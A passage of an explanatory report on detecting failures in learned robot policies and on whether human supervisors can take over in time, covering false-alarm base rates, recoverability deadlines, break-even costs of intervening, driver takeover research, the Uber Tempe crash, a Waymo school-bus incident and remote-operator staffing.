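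The condition that new runs resemble the old ones is harder to meet. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists several causes of mismatch in real use, including worn hardware, drifting sensors, and changes in the surroundings or in how people operate the robot. New tasks can also make false alarms much more common. In the *RESCUE* study, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues trained a detector modelled on SAFE and chose its threshold on validation runs to give 5% false alarms. On tasks outside the training set, its false alarm rate averaged 26.5%.

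The most extreme case is in *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026), which tested a robot arm carrying a loose box on a tray at top speed. Ten versions of FAIL-Detect flagged every run as a failure, including the successful ones. A correctly calibrated threshold would almost never do this on runs like those used to set it, so the problem was probably poor calibration more than weak scores.

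The guarantee also ends at the first alarm. Once a person or program has intervened, the run no longer resembles the undisturbed, successful runs used to set the threshold, and Liu and colleagues make no claim about false alarms after that point.

### When failures are rare

Suppose that calibration works perfectly and a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

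$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 runs of three robots.

| Runs that fail | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

As with the stalled-gripper detector earlier, an alarm becomes less likely to be correct as the robot becomes more reliable. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same point about cars, where collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system gives mostly false warnings.

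If one run in 1,000 fails, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. Conformal prediction needs about 1,100 successful runs to set a threshold that strict, and any change to the policy could make those runs out of date.

An alarm can be worth acting on even if few alarms are real. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* observes that most fire alarms are false, yet people accept the small inconvenience because a real one can save lives. Whether to act depends on what can still be done when the alarm sounds, and on how bad it would be to respond to a false alarm or ignore a real one.

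### How long a failing run can be saved

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured how late an intervention could come and still work. As simulated robots attempted tasks, a program saved the complete state of the scene and the policy at the end of every action chunk. The researchers then restarted from saved moments, tried a response, and checked whether the robot finished within the original limit of 220 steps. They ran 128,340 of these restarts, with OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$ as the policies. To check the method, they replayed 3,000 saved moments under the original conditions, and every replay reproduced the arm's recorded motion exactly.

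They tried two responses. In the first, the policy continued with small random disturbances added to the arm's movements so that the run could turn out differently. The second was a scripted recovery of 20 or 30 steps, in which the arm froze, lowered and released anything it was gripping, and backed away before the policy resumed.

The recoverability horizon is the last moment in a failing run at which a given intervention could still rescue it with a stated probability. In symbols,

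$$H = \max\{\,t : \max_{a} Q(s_t, a) \ge \tau\,\}$$

where $Q(s_t,a)$ is the probability of success after response $a$ from the state at time $t$, and $\tau$ is the required probability, 50% in the main results. The researchers started with four restarts per response at each moment and added more, up to 16, in close cases. They estimated the probabilities cautiously, so a moment qualified only if at least three restarts out of four, or ten out of 16, succeeded.

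The table counts the failures that had at least one qualifying moment. For the last two rows, the researchers deliberately weakened the policy by adding noise to its movements.

| Policy and conditions | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered scenes | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, altered scenes | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
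| OpenVLA-OFT, strong noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable if either response was allowed. For the other 32, neither response would have made a rescue likely, however early the alarm came. The script more than doubled the number of recoverable failures for OpenVLA-OFT in altered scenes, but it made outcomes worse for the weakened policy. A noisy policy can often succeed if it keeps running, and the script uses up part of its remaining time.

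The horizon often passed early. For OpenVLA-OFT in altered scenes, the median horizon was step 44 for continuing and step 64 with the script. The stalled-gripper detector raised its alarm at step 133 on average. When the robot later dropped an object, the horizon for continuing had typically passed 34 steps before the drop, so a person who waited to see the object fall would have been too late for the policy to recover by itself.

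The detectors don't account for all of this lateness. An alarm at a random moment would also have come after the horizon in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, because so much of each run lies beyond it. The chance of rescue also doesn't always fall steadily. In 8 of 20 failures that the researchers examined more closely, the script's chance of success fell and then rose again by more than random variation would explain, so a person who missed one opportunity might get another.

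### Other ways to measure the deadline

CheckVLA uses a related measure, the irreversibility time, which is the earliest moment after which none of the tested repairs can restore success. When the alarm sounds, it attempts a modest repair in which the same policy recomputes the end of the current action chunk. This takes about 0.3 seconds. An alarm counts as timely only if the new actions can start before the irreversibility time.

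The recoverability horizon is the stricter measure because it requires a stated chance of success rather than just some success. It also shows how the deadline differs between responses. Both measures depend on which responses the researchers tried, and a better one would push either deadline later.

Liu and colleagues tested CheckVLA on 12 simulated household tasks, in which they knocked or moved objects, pushed the robot's base or briefly shifted its joints. CheckVLA gave timely alarms in 77.9% of the runs that would have failed, compared with 48.6% for a version retrained without information about the robot's actions. However, a single repair rescued only 16.9% of failing runs, even with the best repair rule. A run can therefore still fail after a timely alarm, because the policy that failed also has to produce the correction.

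Shangguan and colleagues found the deadline by experiment on a real arm. When the box slid off the tray in one run, they replayed the same motion and pressed the emergency stop at different times, using binary search to find the last moment at which stopping kept the box on the tray. They counted any later alarm as false, even if the box did fall. Of the falls that the best version of their detector either caught in time or missed altogether, it caught 98.5% in time, and 94.4% of its alarms were correct and in time.

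Those alarms came when 93% of the time to the deadline had passed. This is efficient for an automatic brake because it avoids stopping the arm long before any danger. But in one example the box would have fallen after 0.86 seconds, so a person would have had only a few hundredths of a second to respond.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

Stopping a run can be worthwhile even when nothing can rescue the attempt, because it saves time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when the time saved would outweigh the successful runs lost to false alarms. They gave one reset a weight of 1 and the running time of a typical successful run a weight of 0.1. For OpenVLA-OFT, such a run takes 97 steps, or about five seconds at 20 steps a second, so a reset is equivalent to almost 50 seconds of robot time.

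Let $c$ be the cost of one step, $T_f$ the length of a failing run and $t_d$ the average step at which the alarm sounds in a failing run. A correct alarm saves

$$c\,(T_f - t_d)$$

The reset doesn't enter into this saving because a failed run ends in a reset anyway.

A false alarm costs much more. The robot would have finished at step $T_s$, but it stops at step $t_{fa}$, needs a reset and has to start the task again. Let $C_{\text{never}}$ be the expected cost of completing a task, including any retries, if nobody ever stops the robot early. The extra cost of a false alarm is then

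$$\Delta + C_{\text{never}}, \qquad \Delta = 1 + c\,(t_{fa} - T_s)$$

The detector breaks even when the total saving equals the total loss:

$$p\,d\,c\,(T_f - t_d) = (1-p)\,f^{*}\,(\Delta + C_{\text{never}})$$

Solving for the false-alarm rate gives

$$f^{*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{\Delta + C_{\text{never}}}$$

Above this rate, it is better to ignore the detector and let every run finish. The table shows the figures for the stalled-gripper detector in altered scenes.

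| | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that fail, $p$ | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Detection rate, $d$ | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Length of a failing run, $T_f$ | 220 | 220 |
| Average alarm step in failing runs, $t_d$ | 133 | 129 |
| Average alarm step in false alarms, $t_{fa}$ | 62 | 63 |
| Natural length of the falsely stopped runs, $T_s$ | 116 | 129 |
| Cost per task without stopping, $C_{\text{never}}$ | 0.297 | 0.255 |
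| Break-even false-alarm rate, $f^{*}$ | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate, $f$ | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, a correct alarm saves 87 steps, which take about as long as 0.09 resets. A false alarm wastes the time of about 1.24 resets, as much as nearly 14 correct alarms save. Over 1,000 attempts, the detector would save the time of about 11 resets and waste that of about 78. The time per completed task would rise by 0.0835 resets, or 28%.

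Better detection would help only a little. Even if a detector caught every failure at the first step, its false-alarm rate could be no higher than about 3% with OpenVLA-OFT and slightly over 2% with $\pi_{0.5}$.

Other detectors used jerky movement, disagreement between sampled actions or, as in SAFE, the policy's internal features. None showed a clear saving over never intervening when the policy was working at full strength. The SAFE-style detector did worst because its many false alarms added about half a reset to each task. Choosing thresholds to minimise cost, instead of aiming for 5% false alarms, produced a threshold that never raised an alarm in five of the eight combinations of detector and response.

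Acting on the SAFE-style detector's alarms saved time in three of six tests on the weakened policies. The largest saving, 0.043 resets per task, came in a test where 34% of runs failed. When failures are common, a detector has more chances to save time and fewer good runs to spoil. These gains are tentative, because no detector showed a clear saving in a stricter comparison that allowed for similarities between variants of the same task.

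These results would have been hard to predict from the usual measures. Most of the same detectors passed tests based on AUC or alarm timing, with 61 favourable verdicts out of 75. AUC can be especially misleading here because every failure in the data was a timeout, so a score that only counted elapsed steps would have an AUC of 100% on whole runs. The stalled-gripper detector's AUC fell from 97.9% on whole runs to 63.7% on only the early part of each run.

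The result also depends on resets being slow. In the study, the stalled-gripper detector still lost more time than it saved when a reset took only as long as two typical successful runs. Extending the same formula suggests that it would break even if a reset took about 0.8 of a run, or roughly four seconds. Resets might be that fast when software can reset the scene, but probably not when a person has to walk over and pick up a block.

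### Adding the cost of harm

The study accounts for time and resets but not for injury or damage, which are the main reasons for overseeing many robots. A robot that times out while reaching for a block only wastes time, but one that keeps pressing on a glass may break it and cut someone.

The following calculation extends the published formula and is not a result from the study. Suppose that every failure causes harm with an average cost of $H$, measured in resets, unless someone stops the robot first. A correct alarm now saves $H$ as well as the remaining time. The cost of never intervening also rises, because each completed task comes with an average of $p/(1-p)$ failures along the way. The break-even rate becomes

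$$f^{*}_H = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,\big[c\,(T_f - t_d) + H\big]}{\Delta + C_{\text{never}} + \frac{p}{1-p}H}$$

With $H$ equal to one reset, the OpenVLA-OFT figures give

$$f^{*}_H = 0.159\cdot\frac{0.879\,(0.090 + 1)}{0.944 + 0.297 + 0.159} \approx 10.9\%$$

This is above the actual rate of 7.25%, so the detector that was too costly is now worth using.

| Harm per failure | Break-even, OpenVLA-OFT | Break-even, $\pi_{0.5}$ |
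|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.45% |
| 1 reset | 10.9% | 5.5% |
| 10 resets | 50% | 27% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For $\pi_{0.5}$, the detector catches only about half the failures, so its false alarms become worthwhile only once the harm exceeds about 1.4 resets, compared with 0.6 for OpenVLA-OFT. As the harm grows very large, the break-even false-alarm rate approaches the detection rate, so any detector that flags failures more often than successes would be worth having.

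The calculation assumes that the alarm comes before the harm and that stopping prevents it. If half of the detected failures had already caused harm before the alarm, the break-even rate for OpenVLA-OFT would fall from 10.9% to 5.9%, and using the detector would again be worse than not using it. An engineer would need to know when the harm occurs, as Shangguan and colleagues do for their falling boxes. The RESCUE data can't show this, because none of the recorded failures caused harm. Where stopping is itself dangerous, as it is for the arm pouring boiling water, a false alarm would also be far worse than a reset.

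### Cheaper responses

A false alarm does less damage if the response is mild. The robot might slow down or back up and try again, for example, without abandoning the attempt. Such a response can still spoil a run that was going well. If it rescues a share $r$ of the runs that would have failed and spoils a share $b$ of those that would have succeeded, the success rate changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,b$$

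The response therefore helps only if $p > b/(r+b)$.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on software agents built from language models. The failure predictor had an AUC of 94%, but acting on its warnings lowered one model's success rate by about 26 percentage points on a question-answering test. In a pilot with another model on a simulated household test, interventions rescued about 12% of failures and spoiled about 56% of successes. By the rule, intervening would help only if more than 82% of attempts failed. About 89% failed, and intervening raised the success rate slightly. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks, with and without interventions, before deployment.

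For CheckVLA, a repair spoiled 2.8% of the runs that would have succeeded and rescued 16.9% of those that would have failed. Repairs therefore raise the success rate if more than about 14% of the runs that set off an alarm would otherwise fail. If CheckVLA's detection and false-alarm rates carried over to a robot that fails once in 100 runs, about 14% of its alarms would be correct, so repairs would spoil about as many runs as they rescued. The robots in its tests failed far more often, and on simulated runs without added disturbances, CheckVLA raised the success rate from 61.4% to 68.9%.

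*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) reports gains with a more reliable policy. Backtrack uses a small detector trained on the policy's internal features. When the detector predicts failure, the arm reverses its recent movements, reopening the gripper if it backs up past a grasp, and the policy tries again. The tests covered ten long simulated tasks, with 2,500 runs per policy.

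| Policy | Without Backtrack | With Backtrack |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 94.7% | 96.3% |

The gain for $\pi_{0.5}$ is uncertain. It was only 0.7 percentage points in the runs Landeg and Tambe had not used to choose the settings, and a version that triggered more readily and made longer retreats lowered the success rate by 1.9 points. There was also little to gain on easier tasks. In one set, $\pi_{0.5}$ already succeeded 124 times for every failure, so spoiling 1% of the successes would have outweighed rescuing every failure.

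These results are consistent with the RESCUE study, which also found that a milder response helped. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used the scripted recovery instead of a reset, the penalty for acting on alarms fell by a factor of 3 to 13, though there was still no clear net benefit for the full-strength policies. Backtrack had a more accurate detector, which caught 80% of $\pi_{0.5}$'s failures with 2.0% false alarms in a separate test. Its robots also had twice the usual time limit, which left room for another attempt, and Landeg and Tambe measured only success, not time. Neither study used a real robot. On a real robot, retracing a movement could knock over something the arm had just put down.

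Slowing down is milder still. Shangguan and colleagues made their tray-carrying arm slow down as the estimated risk rose. In the example where the box would have fallen after 0.86 seconds, the arm delivered it in 1.3 seconds instead of the planned 1.2. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. If a false alarm adds only a tenth of a second, many false alarms are acceptable.

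In all these tests, the response began automatically. When a person has to act on the alarm, their delay uses up some of the time left in the run. The alarm for OpenVLA-OFT came an average of 87 steps before the run timed out, or a little over four seconds at 20 steps a second. Someone who needed five seconds to look up, understand the problem and press reset would have saved no time.

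## Can a person take over in time?

A person taking over from a robot has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. Most measurements of how long this takes come from driving simulators, where an automated car drives for a while and then leaves the driver to deal with a problem such as a stopped vehicle ahead.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over from an automated car. They measured takeover time from the alert, or from the event on the road if there was no alert, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds. A car at 45 miles per hour covers about 55 metres in that time.

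Average takeover times for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People take longer when they have time to spare, which they use to check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take the wheel. Drivers who had to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds in one experiment, while drivers who saw a 60-second countdown in another took almost 20.

An average also hides the slowest people, who are the ones most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. A rough calculation gives an idea of how slow the outliers might be. In the studies that reported both figures, the mean takeover time was 1.123 times the median. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, its spread $\sigma$ satisfies

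$$e^{\sigma^2/2} = 1.123 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma \approx 0.48$$

With a mean of 2.72 seconds, one driver in 20 would then need more than 5.3 seconds, and one in 100 more than 7.4.

The stalled-gripper alarm left about four seconds to respond. An average driver in a simulator would have responded in that time, but a driver already sits within reach of the controls and faces the right way, which may not be true of someone supervising a robot.

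### What makes a takeover slower

Researchers can time each stage, for instance by recording when the driver's eyes return to the road and when their hands reach the wheel, but most studies report only the total time. The conditions that lengthen the total give some idea of which stage is slow.

How quickly drivers notice an alert depends on its type. They responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a visual signal alone, although Zhang and colleagues had five or fewer studies for each comparison. Traffic, which gives the driver more to understand and decide, added about half a second. Holding a device like a phone or tablet added 1.3 seconds. Some of that delay is the time it takes to move. In a separate experiment by Zhang's group, drivers took longer to move their arms from the other task to the controls than to perceive and understand the alert.

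Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 conditions so that they could change one circumstance at a time. The table starts from an urgent situation with a sound alert, no other road users to consider, and a driver whose hands are empty and who is looking at something else. The car is at Level 3 or above on the scale of the engineering body SAE, where the driver may look away until the car requests a takeover. At Level 2, the driver has to watch the road throughout.

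| Circumstance | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 car | 1.62 s |
| Alert also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| Driver is not looking at another task | 1.95 s |
| Driver must consider other road users | 2.58 s |
| Alert makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Situation is not urgent | 3.43 s |

The effects multiply in this model, so a driver who is holding a device and has to consider other road users would need about 3.25 seconds.

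### Fast takeovers can still go wrong

Takeover time alone is a poor measure of success, because a driver who brakes after one second has a short takeover time even if the car behind then hits them. A short time may also be a bad sign, since people respond fastest when they have no time to look around. One earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise found that drivers with more warning took over later but drove better afterwards. According to that review, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. According to another, ten seconds is adequate. Both figures are far above the average takeover time because the driver also needs time to choose a manoeuvre and carry it out.

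Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018) tried to predict how well drivers take over, as well as how quickly, in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*. They fitted their models to 753 simulated takeovers and checked them against 729 more from other experiments. The models accurately predicted the probability of a crash and how close the car came to one. The amount of warning, the density of traffic and whether the driver had taken over before all mattered a great deal, while the driver's age and the task they had been doing mattered little. The models may not carry over to other emergencies, because the original experiments all had two crashed cars blocking the lane.

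### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

Most participants in these experiments know that a takeover is likely within the hour, whereas someone who supervises a robot at work may wait weeks for one.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to check that the machine does it properly. But Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened.

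The person also loses what psychologists call situation awareness, which is knowledge of what is going on and what will probably happen next. If they had been steering the robot arm, they would have felt or seen the awkward grasp and known that the block was sitting loosely in the gripper. When they look up at an alarm instead, they have to work that out from a single view. Bainbridge notes that plant operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

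People's skills also fade when a machine does the work, because they get less practice. Yet the machine hands over control when something unusual has happened, so the person needs to be better than average when they are out of practice.

These problems get worse as the robot improves. After the crash described below, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the research and found complacency, meaning too little checking of an automated system, in settings from air traffic control to a passenger ship that ran aground. People were worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely failed. Someone supervising a learned policy that drops one block in a hundred is therefore likely to be less attentive than someone supervising a policy that drops one in ten, even though catching the rarer failures takes more attention.

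### False alarms and missing alarms

A detector should relieve the person of constant watching, but if it often raises false alarms, they respond to fewer of its alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave people a demanding main task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly half of the alarms if half were real. Most of the rest answered nearly all or nearly none.

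For the stalled-gripper detector in familiar scenes, only about one alarm in nine would be real. An operator who responded to one alarm in nine, chosen at random, would ignore eight of the nine real alarms in 1,000 runs. A live picture of the robot would help, since the operator could check an alarm at a glance.

When alarms are usually right, people make the opposite mistake and stop checking for themselves. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and prompted them when an event needed a response. The computer missed a few events that the instruments showed correctly. Students with the computer caught 59% of these events, while students who flew without it caught 97%.

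On these numbers, an alarm might add little for an attentive person. The stalled-gripper detector caught 88% of failures in altered scenes. If the operator acted on all of those alarms and noticed 59% of the remaining failures, about 95% would be caught, slightly fewer than the students caught without an alarm. The comparison favors the unaided person, because a short experiment doesn't test whether they could stay as attentive for a whole shift. An alarm is most useful where nobody could realistically watch all the time.

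### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, an Uber employee, was behind the wheel, and her phone was streaming a television show. Uber's rules required her to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

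The car's records and the cabin video allowed the NTSB to reconstruct the last six seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software labels her a vehicle | |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds, and the software plans a gentle slowdown | |
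| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software had tracked the pedestrian throughout but kept changing her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second because Uber worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard and the operator was meant to step in, but the car did not alert the operator when the second began.

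About 19 minutes earlier, on the same trip, the car had sounded an alert because the automated system was disengaging. The operator took control three seconds later, close to the average in the simulator studies. She could evidently respond to an alarm, but the alert before the crash left her a fifth of a second to do so.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Its summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, lists the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely looked at the cabin videos.

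By then the operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. That evening, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the lap before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened, and nothing went wrong. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency. She was also deliberately breaking the rules, so the case is weaker evidence about what happens to someone who is trying to watch.

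The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which Uber switched off during tests because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on and no response from the driver. In 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the car missed her, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 miles per hour. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the predicted impact, which is too late for most people to take over but was early enough to avoid the pedestrian in most of the simulations. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

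### The school bus in Austin

A robotaxi in Austin, Texas, had far more time. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

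Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo then sent the company's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

The agent didn't need to take over the driving, and the car was already in a safe position, but the agent misunderstood the scene. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered wrongly, and its account doesn't include what the agent could see or how long they took to answer. Other drivers were passing the bus, which may have made it look as if traffic was free to move, but that is a guess.

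The case also shows a limit of one safeguard Waymo describes, its cars' ability to reject an agent's advice. The car had stopped for the bus by itself, then moved because a person told it there was no reason to wait. A remote agent may be useful because the car is uncertain, but that uncertainty also makes it hard for the car to detect wrong advice.

Waymo had told regulators in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, after earlier cases of its cars passing school buses. The January case came after that notice, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another from 25 March.

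### Network delay

Remote operators face a transmission delay that a driver in the car doesn't. Senator Markey asked seven companies about this delay in the same inquiry that produced Tesla's letter on remote driving. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave no figure and replied that its trucks operate safely without remote help. In its letter of 17 February 2026, Waymo reported a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and about 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines.

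A question and its answer each cross the network once, which takes about 0.3 seconds in total for an American agent and 0.5 for one overseas. Waymo says that the whole exchange, including the time the agent needs to look and reply, takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so the extra 0.2 seconds for an overseas agent is a small part of the wait. Most of the wait is probably the agent's thinking time, which a faster network can't shorten.

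The delay matters much more when the distant person steers. With a total delay of half a second, a car at 10 miles per hour travels 2.2 metres before it responds to something the operator could have seen. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the inquiry report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. According to the report, no research or federal standard has identified a delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

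Medians also don't show the longest delays. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, reported a usual delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds but a worst case of 500. Waymo's letter gives no worst case. Tesla, whose operators may drive the car remotely, gave neither an average nor a worst case. It said that an operator can start driving only when the car is stationary, and that the system checks connection quality before accepting commands.

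In his report, Markey asks whether a slow connection gave the Austin agent an outdated image. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's typical delay is the shorter one, and the stop arms were still out when the car passed. An image a few tenths of a second old would probably have shown the same bus with the same signals.

### Monitoring the person's attention

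After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that follow the operator's gaze. If the operator looks away from the road for several seconds, the system alerts them at once and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said that the cameras and the return of a second operator began to address the problem, but its report contains no measurements of how well they worked.

The glance data from the crash suggest that monitoring the operator would have been most useful for giving a supervisor reason to end the trip early. She looked down six seconds before impact, so if the alert had sounded after three seconds, she would have had about three seconds left. She had taken that long to respond to the earlier alert, so she would probably have been too late to stop. But in the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. A supervisor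 would have received seven reports in those minutes, and one more for the 26.5-second glance on the previous lap.

The other 16 glances were each under three seconds and would not have set off the alert, although together they added to the time her eyes were off the road. A camera that measures only where the eyes point would also miss someone who stares at the road while thinking about something else.

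### Earlier and clearer warnings

A longer warning gives people more time to act, but they also respond more slowly. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers took over in 1.14 seconds on average when they had three seconds before the system reached its limit, and in 3.04 seconds when they had seven. The four extra seconds of warning left about two more seconds for the manoeuvre. The figures come from different experiments, so the exact gain is uncertain.

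Earlier warning is hard to get from a learned robot. A car can signal well in advance that it is leaving its mapped area, but a failure detector can usually warn earlier only with a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms and gives people a reason to ignore its alarms.

Making the alert more noticeable is easier. In the statistical model, adding a sound to an alert cut the average takeover time by about half a second, and adding vibration cut it by another third of a second. Drivers who could anticipate the request, for example from the weather or its regular timing, were also about half a second faster. Showing operators a rising risk score before it crosses the threshold might provide some of this benefit, though these studies did not test that.

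### Practising failures

Drivers took control one second faster on their second attempt than on their first, one of the largest effects that Zhang and colleagues found. Repetition also had a strong effect in the models of Gold and colleagues, so practice takeovers look promising.

However, the second attempt usually came in the same experiment, when the driver had just learned what to expect, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gain lasts for months. The overall average of 2.72 seconds may also be too low for real roads, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition, while a driver whose car has worked perfectly for a year is closer to someone taking over for the first time.

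If people miss failures because failures are rare, an employer could stage some, such as by deliberately making a robot arm miss a grasp and checking whether the operator notices. This practice might help operators maintain both the habit of looking and the skill of taking over. Uber added exercises in emergency manoeuvres to its training after the crash, but the NTSB reports no before-and-after results.

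### Stopping before asking

The most direct remedy is to have the robot stop safely before it asks for help, which removes the deadline. Aurora says its trucks should remain safe even if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its cars look for a safe place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection. The companies' letters describe these designs but don't include test results.

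Markey's report points out that this assumes the car can reach a safe place without guidance, even though it may be requesting help because its software can't determine what to do. Waymo has a tool for cars that get stuck next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can use it to prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

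In Tempe, the software predicted the collision only 1.2 seconds ahead, so stopping would not have saved the pedestrian unless the car had also detected the danger sooner or braked harder. In Austin, the car stopped before sending its question to a person, who still answered incorrectly. Because the car was stationary, Waymo had time for a slower and more careful check, such as asking a second agent before the car passed a bus it had already stopped for.

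## How many robots can one person oversee?

A second opinion on every school bus would take up agents' time, and each agent already serves many cars. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, gave a simple formula for how many robots one person can serve, which they called the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time $N$, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and the interaction time $I$, which is how long the person then needs to help it:

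$$F = \frac{N + I}{I}$$

A robot arm that works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of ten, because nine other arms can work unaided while a person helps one. The interaction time has to include the time the person takes to find out what is wrong. If finding the problem adds another minute, the fan-out falls to 5.5.

False alarms also reduce the fan-out, even though the robot performs just as well. Dismissing a false alarm is usually quicker than rescuing a robot, but it still interrupts the person's other work.

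### When requests queue

The formula uses averages, so a company that hires only enough people for the average will be short-staffed much of the time. In an invented example, 3,000 robots each request help once every two hours, and each answer takes two minutes. The fan-out is 60, so 50 people are busy on average. The company has 70 on duty.

The 20 extra people are enough to cover ordinary chance variation. If requests arrive independently, the number in progress typically varies by about seven either side of 50. By the standard formula for staffing call centres, about 70% of requests would wait if 52 people were on duty, usually for a minute or so. With 70 people, only about one request in 200 would wait.

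This changes when something affects many robots at once. The table shows what happens if every robot requests help three times as often.

| | Ordinary hour | Tripled requests |
|---|---|---|
| New requests per hour | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| People needed | 50 | 150 |
| Requests that 70 people can answer | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Growth of the backlog per hour | None | 2,400 |

After one hour, 2,400 requests are waiting. If the 70 people answer them in order of arrival, a new request waits 2,400/2,100 hours, or about 69 minutes. If requests then return to normal, the backlog shrinks by only 600 an hour and takes another four hours to clear. The surge would barely show in the daily average, because one tripled hour raises the average number of people needed that day from 50 to about 54.

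The calculation assumes that robots keep sending new requests while they wait. If each robot instead stands still until it gets an answer, requests arrive more slowly as more robots stop. In that case, about 1,240 robots would be waiting after an hour, and a new request would take about 35 minutes to reach a person. If the surge continued, the queue would level off at about 1,600 robots, more than half the fleet.

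### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

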